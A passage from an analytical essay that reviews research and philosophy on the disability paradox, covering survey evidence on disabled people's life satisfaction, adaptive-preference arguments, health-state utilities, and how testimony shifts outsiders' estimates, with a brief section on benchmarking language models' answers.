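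This is still an interpretation of a small number of interviews, and Pols and Limburg had to infer how people reasoned from what they talked about. The interviewees weren't uniformly cheerful, which makes it less likely that they were pretending to be happier than they were. One man depended on nurses to connect his feeding bags, and said his daily life had become worse since he got the tube because he was stuck at home waiting for them.

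Some attitudes also changed for ordinary reasons. A man who had refused a feeding tube agreed to one after he nearly choked to death, and then looked forward to it. Pols and Limburg think it's a mistake to describe this as a response shift in the psychological sense, because the tube now solved a problem he hadn't had before. A questionnaire about feeding tubes would record that his answer had changed, but not why.

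### Incomplete recovery after the onset of disability

Much of the evidence so far compares different people at one time. Panel surveys collect ratings from the same people year after year, so they can show how someone's ratings change when they become disabled. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that people return to their earlier level of happiness.

Two nationally representative panels followed people before and after they acquired a long-term disability. The first included 679 such people among its 39,987 participants and followed them for an average of about seven years before the onset and seven years after it. The second included 272 among its 27,406 participants and followed them for an average of about three and a half years before and five years after. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). On a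 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, this would be a fall of 0.8 to 2.5 points. In both panels, happiness recovered little afterwards.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, are more optimistic. Using a statistical model that compares each person with themselves over time, they estimated that people recover about 30 to 50 percent of the lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability is. They describe their calculations as illustrative. At those rates, a person who initially lost 2 points would end up 1 to 1.4 points below their old level.

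Averages hide differences between people. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) used data on 11,680 people, of whom 307 became disabled over four years. Becoming disabled severely reduced life satisfaction, but after four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones.

These studies disagree about how much people recover, but they all find some lasting loss, as some outsiders expect. Some of the apparent lack of recovery could come from conditions that got worse after onset. People may have adapted to each stage and then been set back by the next.

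The panels also give some support to the accuracy of insider reports. If disabled people quickly lowered their standards enough to hide their losses, their ratings should have recovered, and in the two large panels they mostly didn't. Such recalibration might still hide part of the loss, but evidently not all of it.

### Lower than average and higher than predicted

Even if there is a lasting loss, outsiders may expect a much larger one. In Lacey and colleagues' survey, people with lung disease rated their quality of life 9.7 points lower than people with neither lung disease nor diabetes rated theirs. But the latter group rated life with lung disease 28.3 points below their own lives, about three times the actual difference. For diabetes, the actual difference was 4.2 points and the predicted one was 19.1.

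These comparisons are rough. The patients were about five years older on average, and part of the predicted loss may come from the difference between rating oneself and rating a description. Still, patients who said their lung condition was similar to the description rated their lives about 18 points higher than outsiders rated the description. To account for half of this gap, patients would have to overrate their own lives by about 9 points. Lacey and colleagues found no sign of a general shift in patients' ratings, so nearly all of this error would have to come from how patients rate themselves. That's possible, but there is much better evidence that outsiders exaggerate the loss. The second premise therefore seems likely for chronic physical conditions like these, though some of the gap may be the patients' error.

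Population surveys are a useful check on studies of volunteers, although the ones below measured different things and none asked outsiders for predictions. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* (An, Roh and Kwon, 2025) used a 2023 government survey of 7,581 disabled adults in South Korea. Interviewers visited people at home and asked how happy they were now, from 0 to 10. Only 35.3 percent answered 7 or more, about half answered between 4 and 6, and 14.1 percent answered 3 or less.

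These results are much less cheerful than those of the studies that made the disability paradox famous. They don't show that disability caused the middling ratings, because the survey had no nondisabled comparison group and more than 80 percent of the participants were 50 or older. Clear unhappiness was also uncommon. Among people with severe disabilities, those in paid work had about four times the odds of being in the happy rather than the unhappy group, after adjustment for the other factors in the survey. Those who said they always faced discrimination had less than a quarter of the odds of those who never did. Happier people may find it easier to get work, so An and colleagues can't tell how much of these differences work and discrimination caused.

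*Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) analyzed a 2007 Swiss telephone survey of 18,760 people in the general population. Impairment and self-rated health were not directly related once all the other variables were taken into account. They were connected only through activity limitations and through circumstances such as social support and paid work. This fits Koch's view that a person's physical condition is a poor guide to how they are doing. But the survey measured perceived health, not life satisfaction, and its list of impairments included poor sleep and lack of energy. Over 70 percent of participants had at least one impairment, so most of these people were not disabled in the usual sense. The paper also cites an Australian survey in which 40 percent of people with a severe or profound impairment called their health good, very good or excellent.

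A more recent Australian study shows how much disabled people differ from each other. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,724 people for up to ten years after they reported a disability or long-term condition in 2011. It measured health-state utility from their answers about health, including physical function, pain and mental health. About 33 percent had high scores throughout and 36.5 percent had low scores throughout. The rest either started in between and improved, or started fairly high and declined.

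Someone with serious physical limitations gets a lower score even if she thinks her life is excellent, because the formula that converts her answers into a utility uses values obtained from the general public. The study is good evidence that many disabled people have lasting health problems, but weaker evidence of how they judge their own lives.

### Who is able to answer

Insider reports can also overstate well-being because of who gives them. The usual example is locked-in syndrome, in which people are conscious but can't speak or move, though most can move their eyes up and down. Graham describes a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues of 65 people with the condition, of whom 72 percent said they were happy and 7 percent wanted euthanasia. By comparison, *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey by Gipson and colleagues in which 35.8 percent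 of healthy people would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and 38.9 percent were unsure.

The people in Bruno and colleagues' survey had survived, could communicate, and presumably had someone to help them answer. People without such help may be much less happy, so the 72 percent figure depends on how many people didn't respond. If half the people who received such a questionnaire didn't answer it, and all of those nonrespondents were unhappy, the true figure would be 36 percent. That assumption is extreme, but a milder one would still lower the figure noticeably.

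Severely ill people can die or become too ill to take part within months of joining a study. Pols and Limburg describe a study of ALS in which 27 patients agreed to be interviewed three months after getting a feeding tube. Nearly half were never interviewed, because five died and eight withdrew when their condition deteriorated. The remaining patients may have been unusually fit, and fitter patients may also benefit more from a feeding tube. Longer studies, such as the six-year *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015), can also report later quality of life only for people who are still alive.

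A study of how people who have lived with locked-in syndrome for years are doing can leave out those who died in the first months. Leaving them out may be a serious mistake if the results are used to advise a newly paralyzed patient about treatment, because that patient could also die early. Leaving out living people who can't communicate is a problem in both cases.

The happiness figure also doesn't mean that locked-in patients were content with everything about their situation. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, 58 percent didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent were happy but didn't want resuscitation. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 patients reported pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking, and most of those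 in pain hadn't told the clinical staff.

### Conditions that insiders rate worse

Pain is the clearest exception to the usual gap. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients with pain gave it a lower health-state utility than people without pain did. They had expected healthy people to underestimate the impact of conditions that have no clear outward sign. A wheelchair is visible, and it's easier to imagine being upset about needing one than to imagine an ache that lasts for years. Pain is also hard to stop noticing, so it may be unusually hard to adapt to. Pols and Limburg make a similar point about nausea and fatigue.

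Depression is probably another exception, although the evidence is less direct. In the Australian study, after adjustment for other factors, people with a psychosocial disability, the category that covers mental illness, were about six times as likely as people without one to be in the low group rather than the high group. The ratio for physical disability was about three and a half. In the Korean survey, people who had felt sad or hopeless for more than two weeks in the past year had odds of being in the happy group that were around 40 percent of other people's. These results are partly true by definition, because low mood is a symptom of depression and the Australian utility measure includes questions about mental health. Depressed people may also judge their lives too harshly. But someone who trusts the high ratings of people with paraplegia needs a good reason not to trust the low ratings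 of people with depression.

These exceptions make it less likely that insiders' ratings are high only because ill people tend to play down their problems or lower their standards. People with chronic pain have the same reasons to do both, yet they rate their condition worse than outsiders do. Outsiders also can't correct their predictions by raising all of them, because that would bring them closer to insiders' ratings of lung disease but even further from insiders' ratings of pain.

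## Whether a satisfied life is a good life, and whose judgement should count

Even if disabled people's ratings are sincere and accurate, so that a woman who rates her life 8 out of 10 is as satisfied as other people who give that answer, an outsider could still think her life is going badly. People sometimes feel satisfied with lives that others have good reason to pity. If disabled people's lives are like that, outsiders are wrong about how satisfied disabled people are but may be right about how good their lives are.

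Two imaginary women both sincerely rate their lives at 8. One has been deaf from birth, uses sign language, has a job and close friends, and would refuse a cure. The other grew up believing that a wife should have no money of her own and should ask permission to leave the house. She lives that way and wouldn't change it. Most people would probably trust the deaf woman's rating more as a guide to how well her life is going, but it's hard to find a reason for this that isn't just a prior opinion about deafness and subjection.

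### What each theory of well-being implies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses three main theories of well-being. They differ in how far they allow an outsider to disagree with someone who is satisfied with their life.

According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. If a disabled person feels fine most of the time, as the dialysis patients did, an outsider who expects her to be miserable is wrong. A life-satisfaction rating is only indirect evidence of how pleasant a life is, because someone can be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure. If both women's days are pleasant, hedonism implies that both are doing well. A hedonist could point out that the wife's happiness depends on her husband staying kind, or that she might be happier if she were free, but could not say that her lack of freedom is bad for her in itself.

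According to desire-fulfillment theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Lowering one's goals can therefore improve one's life by bringing wants closer to circumstances. Both women again do well. The theory also counts unfulfilled desires that a satisfaction rating may not reveal, such as a contented man's wish to walk again.

Some versions of this theory count only the desires a person would have under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed. These versions might distinguish the two women's cases. Perhaps the wife would want independence once she had tried it, while the deaf woman would still want to be deaf once she knew what hearing was like. But nobody can observe these hypothetical desires, and outsiders are likely to imagine the ones they already expect.

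Objective list theories leave outsiders the most room to disagree with a person about how well her life is going. Under these theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The lists commonly include happiness, achievement, knowledge, close relationships and autonomy. The wife lacks autonomy, so on this view her life is missing something important however happy she is.

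Whether the deaf woman's life is missing anything depends on how the list describes the goods. Early versions of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list made the use of all five senses a requirement for a flourishing life, which implied that no deaf or blind person could flourish. Since about 2000, her list has instead included being able to use the senses, which people can do with any combination of them. David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch similarly treat music and visual art as two sources of one good, aesthetic experience, which a deaf person can get without music.

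According to the encyclopedia's entry, nobody has a principled way to decide how broad these descriptions should be. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an objective list to settle the matter. If autonomy is described broadly enough, even the wife might have it, since she lives by values she endorses.

Philosophers who use such lists also disagree about the facts. Dan Brock argued that serious disabilities keep people from valuable activities and limit their control over their lives, however satisfied they become. Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter reply that the main forms of impairment are compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. Testimony can help here even if we don't rely on satisfaction ratings. The encyclopedia's entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralyzed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20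 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, had a lover, traveled and exhibited her art. She may have picked the best parts of her life, as anyone might, but an outsider can check most of these claims against a list of goods.

A survey of 5,248 people in four countries came close to measuring well-being with such a list. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) compared seven groups, each with a different condition, to a healthy group. One questionnaire covered health. Another covered capability, meaning what people are able to do and be, with questions about stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The table gives each group's difference from the healthy group in standard deviations.

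| Condition | Loss in health | Loss in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing loss | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Arthritis | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Depression | 1.26 | 1.22 |

Hearing loss and arthritis lowered capability much less than they lowered health, while depression lowered both about equally. So someone who judges lives by a broad list of goods shouldn't assume that a large loss of health means an equally large loss of well-being. The survey provides little evidence about people like the deaf woman, because about 60 percent of the hearing-loss group were 55 or older and many had probably lost their hearing late in life. People also rated their own capabilities, and might have rated them too high if they had lowered their expectations.

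### The adaptive preference argument

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by lowering their wants to fit limited options. Jon Elster introduced the idea in 1983 with Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The argument that applies this idea to disability has three premises.

1. Disability takes away options that the person would otherwise have had.
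2. Disabled people are content because they have lowered their wants to fit the options that remain.
3. Contentment that comes about in this way is a poor guide to what is good for a person.

If all three are true, disabled people's contentment is a poor guide to how good their lives are.

The first premise is true of many disabilities, but disability can also add options. Deaf people have sign languages and a culture of their own. In *Disability and mere difference*, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) reply that a hearing person can learn to sign, while a deaf person can't listen to classical music. Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, calls this simplistic because it ignores experiences that only deaf people have. Kahane and Savulescu may be right that hearing people have more options overall. But more options don't always make a life better, and Barnes points out that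 nobody thinks Ebenezer Scrooge is better off than Bob Cratchit just because his money lets him do more.

The second premise is partly true of some people who become disabled as adults, like the woman with ALS who stopped comparing her life with one in which she could walk. It fits people disabled from birth less well. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, a woman who has never heard may never have wanted to. And some people who become disabled change their minds because they learn what the condition is like, which makes their new preference better informed than the old one.

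Elster and Nussbaum give different reasons for the third premise. Elster objects that the fox changed his mind without reflection, just because the grapes were out of reach. That objection would also cast doubt on many preferences that have nothing to do with disability. People adjust their wants when they emigrate, marry or have children, and hardly anyone dismisses what they then say about their lives. The encyclopedia's entry argues that the same criteria should apply to all these changes, and that treating disabled people's reports as uniquely unreliable is an injustice.

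For Nussbaum, the problem is that the person has settled for something worse. Barnes's best-known reply concerns this version. If the question is whether disability makes lives worse, a critic needs independent evidence and can't simply assume that it does in order to dismiss the people who say otherwise. Barnes developed her views on the subject in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016).

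Barnes also argues from history. In the 1950s, most people ignored what gay people said about their own lives, and in the 1980s they ignored what transgender people said. The majority was often wrong, and its mistakes did serious harm. Barnes argues that we need very good reasons to conclude that disabled people are systematically mistaken, though she doesn't claim that they are infallible.

Barnes's objection to circular reasoning seems right, but it might appear to protect the wife's testimony too, since her critics also seem to assume that subjection is bad. In *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability*, Forsdyke (2025) similarly argues that if the members of a group encourage one another to starve themselves, their agreement that extreme thinness is good for them doesn't make it so.

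The wife's case gives some independent reason for doubt. Her husband benefits from her acceptance and could punish her for complaining, and the people who raised her taught her that this is how a good wife lives. The deaf woman has probably heard all her life that deafness is a misfortune, so social pressure is a less likely explanation of her contentment. It could still play some part. Deaf friends may encourage her to be proud of being deaf, and some disabled people may exaggerate how well they are doing because they expect others to discount what they say.

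Begon offers another way to separate the two women. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what society owes them. The wife's contentment may accurately reflect how her life feels, but it doesn't show that she has no claim to money of her own. Likewise, a deaf man may be happy without an interpreter at the hospital and still be entitled to one. On this view, people can reject contentment as a measure of justice without calling anyone irrational, and that may be most of what they want to say about the wife.

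### Disability as a mere difference

Barnes also argues that disability is a "mere difference". *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one’s child?* quotes her definition, on which a disability makes someone physically unusual but doesn't "by itself or automatically" make them worse off. She contrasts this with the bad-difference view, on which disability would still be bad for people in a society that fully accommodated them. She defends her view only for physical disabilities.

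The mere-difference view is less radical than it sounds. Barnes accepts that disability tends to make people's lives worse in present circumstances, and that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled isn't. She also accepts that some disadvantages would remain even if there were no prejudice. For example, she has limited mobility and would find running and lifting hard in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages systematically lower a person's overall well-being. So the finding that disabled people are on average somewhat less satisfied than others doesn't refute her, although Hiller's argument that prejudice can't explain the whole difference counts against her to some extent.

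Kahane and Savulescu's main objection is about causing disability. If deafness were a mere difference, they argue, it should be permissible to make a child deaf, as it might be to change the color of the child's hair. But almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for a pregnant woman to take a drug knowing it would make her child deaf and blind.

Barnes agrees that this would be wrong and offers other explanations. Causing a disability can interfere with someone's life without their consent and risks giving them a life they won't like, and becoming disabled brings difficulties of its own, such as having to learn new ways of doing things. Kahane and Savulescu reply that these explanations don't cover every case, since a child deaf from birth, for example, has no earlier life to adjust from. They also think people object to all such cases for one reason, the harm that disability does to well-being.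 Barnes answers that she wouldn't expect a single reason, since the cases differ in consent, stigma and the relationship between the people involved.

The hardest case for Barnes is a drug that makes a fetus deaf and has no other effect. If giving it is wrong because it interferes with the child, then giving a drug that makes a deaf fetus able to hear seems wrong too. Barnes accepts some symmetry between the two, though she says that the mere-difference view doesn't require it, and that causing deafness can be worse because it exposes the child to prejudice. Many people will find even this hard to believe, but their disbelief is weak evidence about well-being, because it may come from the same pessimistic picture of disabled life that leads outsiders to predict disabled people's satisfaction so badly.

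Forsdyke reports another argument from Kahane and Savulescu that doesn't depend on such convictions. They argue that even without prejudice, a condition can be bad in the sense that it tends to produce more bad experiences than good ones. The panel surveys, in which people's happiness fell lastingly after they became disabled, are some evidence for this. The surveys can't show what would happen in a society without prejudice, so they don't settle the dispute, but they make it harder to treat neutrality as the default.

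Chronic pain is a problem for any view that covers all physical disabilities. Barnes cites a woman named LaSpina who is proud to be disabled and regards her pain as part of that. Forsdyke counters with the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer, who has written that he would give anything to be rid of his chronic pain. Forsdyke also argues that a person whose pain rises from 2 out of 10 to 9 doesn't gain a correspondingly richer culture or stronger character. This objection seems decisive for severe chronic pain, but it doesn't apply to deafness, which isn't painful.

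Jeff McMahan has argued that if each disability were neutral by itself, a combination of them would be neutral too, yet someone with every disability would plainly be badly off. Asch and Wasserman have a good answer. A person can lose one way of getting something valuable and do just as well with the others, but someone who keeps losing them eventually has none left. Even so, each loss is a disadvantage in one respect, because it leaves the person with fewer alternatives. The deaf woman's life may be as good as anyone's now, but losing her sight would harm her more than it would harm a hearing person, since she relies on her eyes for conversation.

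### Why generalizations about disability may fail

Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, consider four interpretations of the claim that disability is typically bad for people and reject all four. They don't conclude that disability is typically harmless, either. They think most disabilities are neutral in themselves, but that no simple generalization holds for their wider effects on people's lives.

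Campbell and Stramondo think disability usually makes a big difference to a life, as religion and nationality do, and that the difference can be good or bad. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates the general idea with invented figures. If a disability made life worse for 40 percent of people, better for 40 percent and neither for 20 percent, it would be misleading to call it harmful, beneficial or neutral, even if the average effect were zero. Campbell and Stramondo also doubt that anyone can say how disabled people would fare without prejudice, because a society without it could take many forms, some better for a given person than others, and we can't observe any of them.

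This position fits the evidence better than the others. It is compatible with both LaSpina and Nadelhoffer, and with a somewhat lower average among disabled people. On this view, the deaf woman's contentment is good evidence about her own life but weak evidence about another deaf person's. Its weakness is that it gives little indication of how large the average harm is, which a health service needs to know when deciding between treatments.

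None of these views about disability implies that subjection is harmless. Barnes and her critics ask how disabled people would fare in a just society, where the deaf woman would still be deaf. The wife's subjection consists of how other people treat her, so a just society would have ended it. Someone can therefore believe the deaf woman and doubt the wife without inconsistency, although the reason has as much to do with justice as with well-being.

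### Whose values should set health-state utilities

Health services often get utilities from the time trade-off, a method that asks people how much length of life they would give up for better health. If people judge ten years in some state to be as good as seven in full health, that state has a utility of 0.7. A treatment that gave a patient ten years in full health instead would add 3 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

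Suppose patients value life with a condition at 0.9 and the public values it at 0.7. Over ten years, using the patients' figure would reduce the gain from a cure from 3 QALYs to 1, but raise the value of keeping someone with the condition alive from 7 QALYs to 9. For disabled people who want both better treatment and for their lives to count fully, using that figure would therefore hurt the first aim and help the second.

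Agencies have usually chosen the public's values. Researchers ask members of the public to value descriptions of health states. Patients then report their symptoms on a standard questionnaire, and the agency looks up the value the public gave to that combination of symptoms. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) reports that guidelines in Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK preferred public values, though Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted patients' valuations of their own health. Sweden preferred values from people who had the condition. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* (van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues, 2019) reports that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the Dutch Health Care Institute still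 preferred the public's values, while the Swedish benefits agency still preferred patients' values.

Patients' ratings of their own health can differ noticeably from the public's values for the same symptoms. Van Dongen and colleagues studied 5,037 Dutch patients with chronic low back pain and found an average utility of 0.52 from the patients' ratings and 0.45 from the public's values. These figures came from rating scales, not time trade-offs. They complicate the earlier finding that patients give pain lower values than other people do, perhaps because these patients were rating their overall health, not just their pain.

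Supporters of using the public's values argue that the public pays for health care, at least where taxes fund it. They also argue that people who don't know which illnesses they will get have no stake in favoring one group of patients over another. A US expert panel made the second argument in 1996, but it wanted values from "fully informed" members of the community. The evidence on outsiders' predictions suggests that ordinary survey respondents are far from fully informed.

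A better argument for public values is that they treat patients with the same symptoms alike. In van Dongen and colleagues' study, the difference between patients' and the public's values was larger for patients who had support from family and friends and smaller for those with other illnesses. If an agency used patients' own values, people could get more or less priority because of how they rate themselves. But this argument supports a single set of values for everyone, and that set could come from patients.

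The main argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. But a time trade-off also requires them to imagine full health, and Brazier and colleagues point out that someone who has been ill for many years may find this as hard as a healthy person finds imagining illness. The dialysis patients, for example, seem to have overestimated how happy they would be without kidney disease. Asking people who have recovered isn't a simple solution either, since the former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy about as low as the public did.

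Asking patients about their own health states also has practical difficulties. People in the worst states may be too ill to answer, and asking a dying patient to imagine a cure may be cruel. Brazier and colleagues estimate very roughly that researchers would have to screen a million people to find 200 in one of the rarer health states.

Whose values a health service uses also affects which conditions get priority. When people in Sweden and China valued their own health, anxiety and depression lowered the values more than any other problem the questionnaire covered. The public tends to give physical problems more weight. A health service that switched to patients' values might therefore spend more on mental illness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that aiming to improve capability would have the same effect.

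Menzel and colleagues argued in a 2002 article that it matters morally why patients' values are higher. In Brazier and colleagues' summary, learning new skills and taking up different activities are admirable ways to adapt, while denying one's limitations, forgetting what full health is like and lowering one's expectations are more doubtful. This distinction applies the adaptive preference argument to only some kinds of adaptation, which is more plausible than applying it to all of them. But we can't tell from a utility of 0.9 which kind produced it, and people will disagree about cases in between. For example, a man who used to play football and now enjoys chess has both lowered an expectation and found a new activity.

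Kahneman, who applied his argument to health with the economist Paul Dolan in 2008, objects to using trade-offs, whether patients or healthy people make them. Someone making a trade-off has to predict how they will feel, and people are bad at this. He would instead measure how people feel from moment to moment, as the dialysis study did, and base the value of a health state on that. This avoids asking patients to imagine being healthy or healthy people to imagine being ill.

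Many economists reply that people give up nothing when they rate their mood, so it's unclear whether one person's 2 is worth the same as another's. Mood ratings also don't show how a state compares with being dead, which a QALY requires. The deeper objection is that Kahneman's proposal builds hedonism into health policy. It would give the contented wife a high score and no weight to lost abilities that a person no longer minds losing. Brazier and colleagues favor a compromise in which the public values health states after learning more about patients' lives.

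### What a language model should be expected to match

The average life satisfaction of people with paraplegia, on a scale from 0 to 10, is a matter of fact. Surveys can mismeasure it, but a language model that answers 4 when good surveys find 7 is wrong, whichever theory of well-being is true. The same goes for questions about mood.

A question about the utility of paraplegia doesn't specify whose values to use. A model that answers with the public's figure may be giving the number that NICE would use. Anyone who counts this as an error is assuming that patients' values should take priority, which is partly a moral claim. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking what value people with paraplegia give to their own health in a time trade-off, since that question has a factual answer.

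Survey results can't fully settle whether life with paraplegia is a good life, because that is partly a moral question. A model could predict disabled people's satisfaction perfectly and still describe their lives as tragic, by attributing their contentment to having given up wanting what they can't have. Its answers about satisfaction wouldn't reveal this, so a test would have to examine separately how it describes and advises disabled people.

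## Whether hearing testimony changes what nondisabled people believe

Few people who have an opinion about life with a disability have seen a survey of disabled people. If they learn that their opinion is too gloomy, it is usually from something a disabled person said or wrote. Knowing how much such testimony changes people's opinions helps in judging a language model. Attentive people may do no better than a model whose estimates lie halfway between those of nondisabled people and those of disabled people, even though such a model might look bad.

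### Three things a listener can learn

*Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness* (Hoppe, 2013) describes a visit to Sarah, a former doctor in Dublin who has multiple sclerosis. Sarah spends most of the day in bed, depends on eight carers and needs someone to feed her. She told Hoppe she was pleased with her life.

A listener could learn from Sarah that she is satisfied, and that this is because her friends visit regularly, the radio has replaced sports, and her illness progressed slowly enough for her to adjust. Knowing the reasons would help him guess better about other people, for example that someone with the same symptoms and no friends nearby might be doing much worse. He might also hope to learn what it is like to be her, lying in bed with the telephone out of reach because a carer forgot it, and still generally in good spirits.

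A person can know one of these things without knowing the others. Many people know that a drug works without knowing how. A good novelist might convey what being bedridden is like without telling readers how many bedridden people are content.

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, gives a reason to think testimony can't convey what a very different life is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Having a first child or becoming disabled may be both.

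Paul's argument is about decisions. On the standard account, a rational person chooses by weighing how good each possible outcome would be for her and how likely it is. If how good an outcome is depends on what living with it would be like, and she can't know this until she has lived with it, she can't assign it a value. Even if she could, the experience might change her preferences, and it isn't clear whether she should go by her present preferences or her later ones.

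Even if Paul is right that nobody can fully grasp Sarah's life by listening to her, a listener may still be able to predict how she would rate it. Similarly, someone born without a sense of smell can learn from other people that most of them enjoy the smell of coffee, even though she can't know what it smells like.

Paul doubts that this kind of evidence can replace imagination in a major personal choice, partly because what is true on average may not be true of the person choosing. Elizabeth Harman replied in 2015 that people can know from testimony that an experience would be good for them without knowing what it would be like. Paul's worry matters to a patient deciding about treatment, but it hardly matters to someone who only needs to estimate the average life satisfaction of people with multiple sclerosis.

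Some training courses have people wear a blindfold or use a wheelchair for a short time to give them some experience of disability. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that people who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than other participants did, and expected to adapt to blindness more slowly themselves. A short time in a blindfold resembles the first day of blindness, so it may reinforce the mistake of imagining the onset of a disability instead of the years that follow.

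### Trusting a stranger's report

The best-known evidence that a bare report can be useful comes from outside disability research. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) compared two ways of predicting one's own feelings. In one experiment, female students each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time, some of the women first saw his photograph and a short profile, with details such as his hometown and favorite movie. Others saw only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with him.

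The women who saw only a stranger's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation, had the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent, but the speed-date result comes from only 25 people, so the exact size of the improvement there is very uncertain.

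Participants wrongly expected the profile to be more useful than the stranger's rating, and so did independent judges. Researchers on a later National Science Foundation grant reported the same neglect of other people's experience in a Korean sample. They also found that people expected a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, though the two were equally useful.

These results should apply to disability only if people with the same condition feel similarly about their lives. Suppose people with some condition rate their lives 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a man who is about to acquire it expects a 4. If his eventual rating is like that of a randomly chosen member of the group, his guess will be off by about 3.6 points (the square root of the average squared error). Copying the rating of one random person with the condition would reduce the error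 to about 2.8 points, and using the average of many such people would reduce it to about 2. Copying one person is better in this example because his own guess is so far from the group's average. If he had expected a 6, his guess would have been better than copying one person, but still worse than using the average.

### Teaching people about adaptation

Several experiments have tried to correct outsiders' estimates by giving them reasons to expect adaptation. For *Disability and sunshine* (2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson had people recall an emotionally difficult event and think about how their feelings had changed over time. People then rated quality of life with paraplegia higher. As in earlier experiments by Ubel and colleagues, an exercise that directed attention to the rest of life didn't have this effect. The recall exercise gave people no new information about paraplegia, which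 suggests that they underestimate adaptation partly because they don't think of it.

The exercise has been less reliable when researchers ask about trade-offs. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (2005), Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel asked 359 people to make person trade-offs, which are choices between saving different numbers of people in different states of health. People who had done the adaptation exercise placed a higher value on saving people with paraplegia. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008), the same three researchers tried the exercise again with four conditions and 1,117 people, and it made no difference. According to a 2005 conference abstract on that experiment by Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, half the participants made time trade-offs and the other half made standard gambles, in which people say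 what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

Damschroder and colleagues speculate that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect to feel, but not how much they would give up to avoid the condition. This is coherent, since mood and utility can vary independently, but their own data fit it imperfectly. Participants who expected a condition to become less upsetting over time also gave it a higher utility, so expected feelings and trade-offs seem to be connected. The exercise may instead have been too weak to change what most people expected.

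None of these participants heard from a disabled person. *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values* (McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain, 2010) reports the most useful experiment for this question. It is a discussion paper, and the journal version is *Understanding the effect of disease adaptation information on general population values* (2011). The experiment tested actual testimony with 200 adults in two towns in South Yorkshire, England. They valued mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis by time trade-off, over 25 years instead of the usual ten.

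Everyone listened to recordings of three patients and discussed each with an interviewer. One patient described hiding her symptoms from her family. Another had taken up swimming and progressed from 35 lengths to a mile. The third had tried being angry about the disease and thought it better to come to terms with it. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to value the states before and after the recordings. The other half first valued them after the recordings, then saw their own values next to those from patients in an earlier study, and valued the states again.

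| Utility, by time trade-off | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, before the recordings | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Group 1, after the recordings | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Group 2, after the recordings | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Group 2, after seeing patients' values | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Patients in the earlier study | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

In the first group, the recordings closed about 40 percent of the gap between the public's and patients' ratings of severe arthritis. They also raised the public's rating of mild arthritis above the patients' rating, though the two had not differed before. The testimony apparently made people more optimistic about arthritis in general without correcting their specific mistakes. One reason may be that the patients on the recordings weren't matched to the three descriptions.

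Forty percent may also be too high. People who answer the same questions twice in front of an interviewer may raise their second answers because they think the researchers want them to. A stricter test compares the two groups' first answers, since chance decided which group heard the recordings first. In that comparison, the recordings closed only about a quarter of the gap for severe arthritis. Judging by how widely the answers varied, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The result therefore conflicts less with the null result from the 1,117 Americans than it seems to, though McTaggart Cowan and colleagues may be right that recordings about a specific disease work better than a general exercise.

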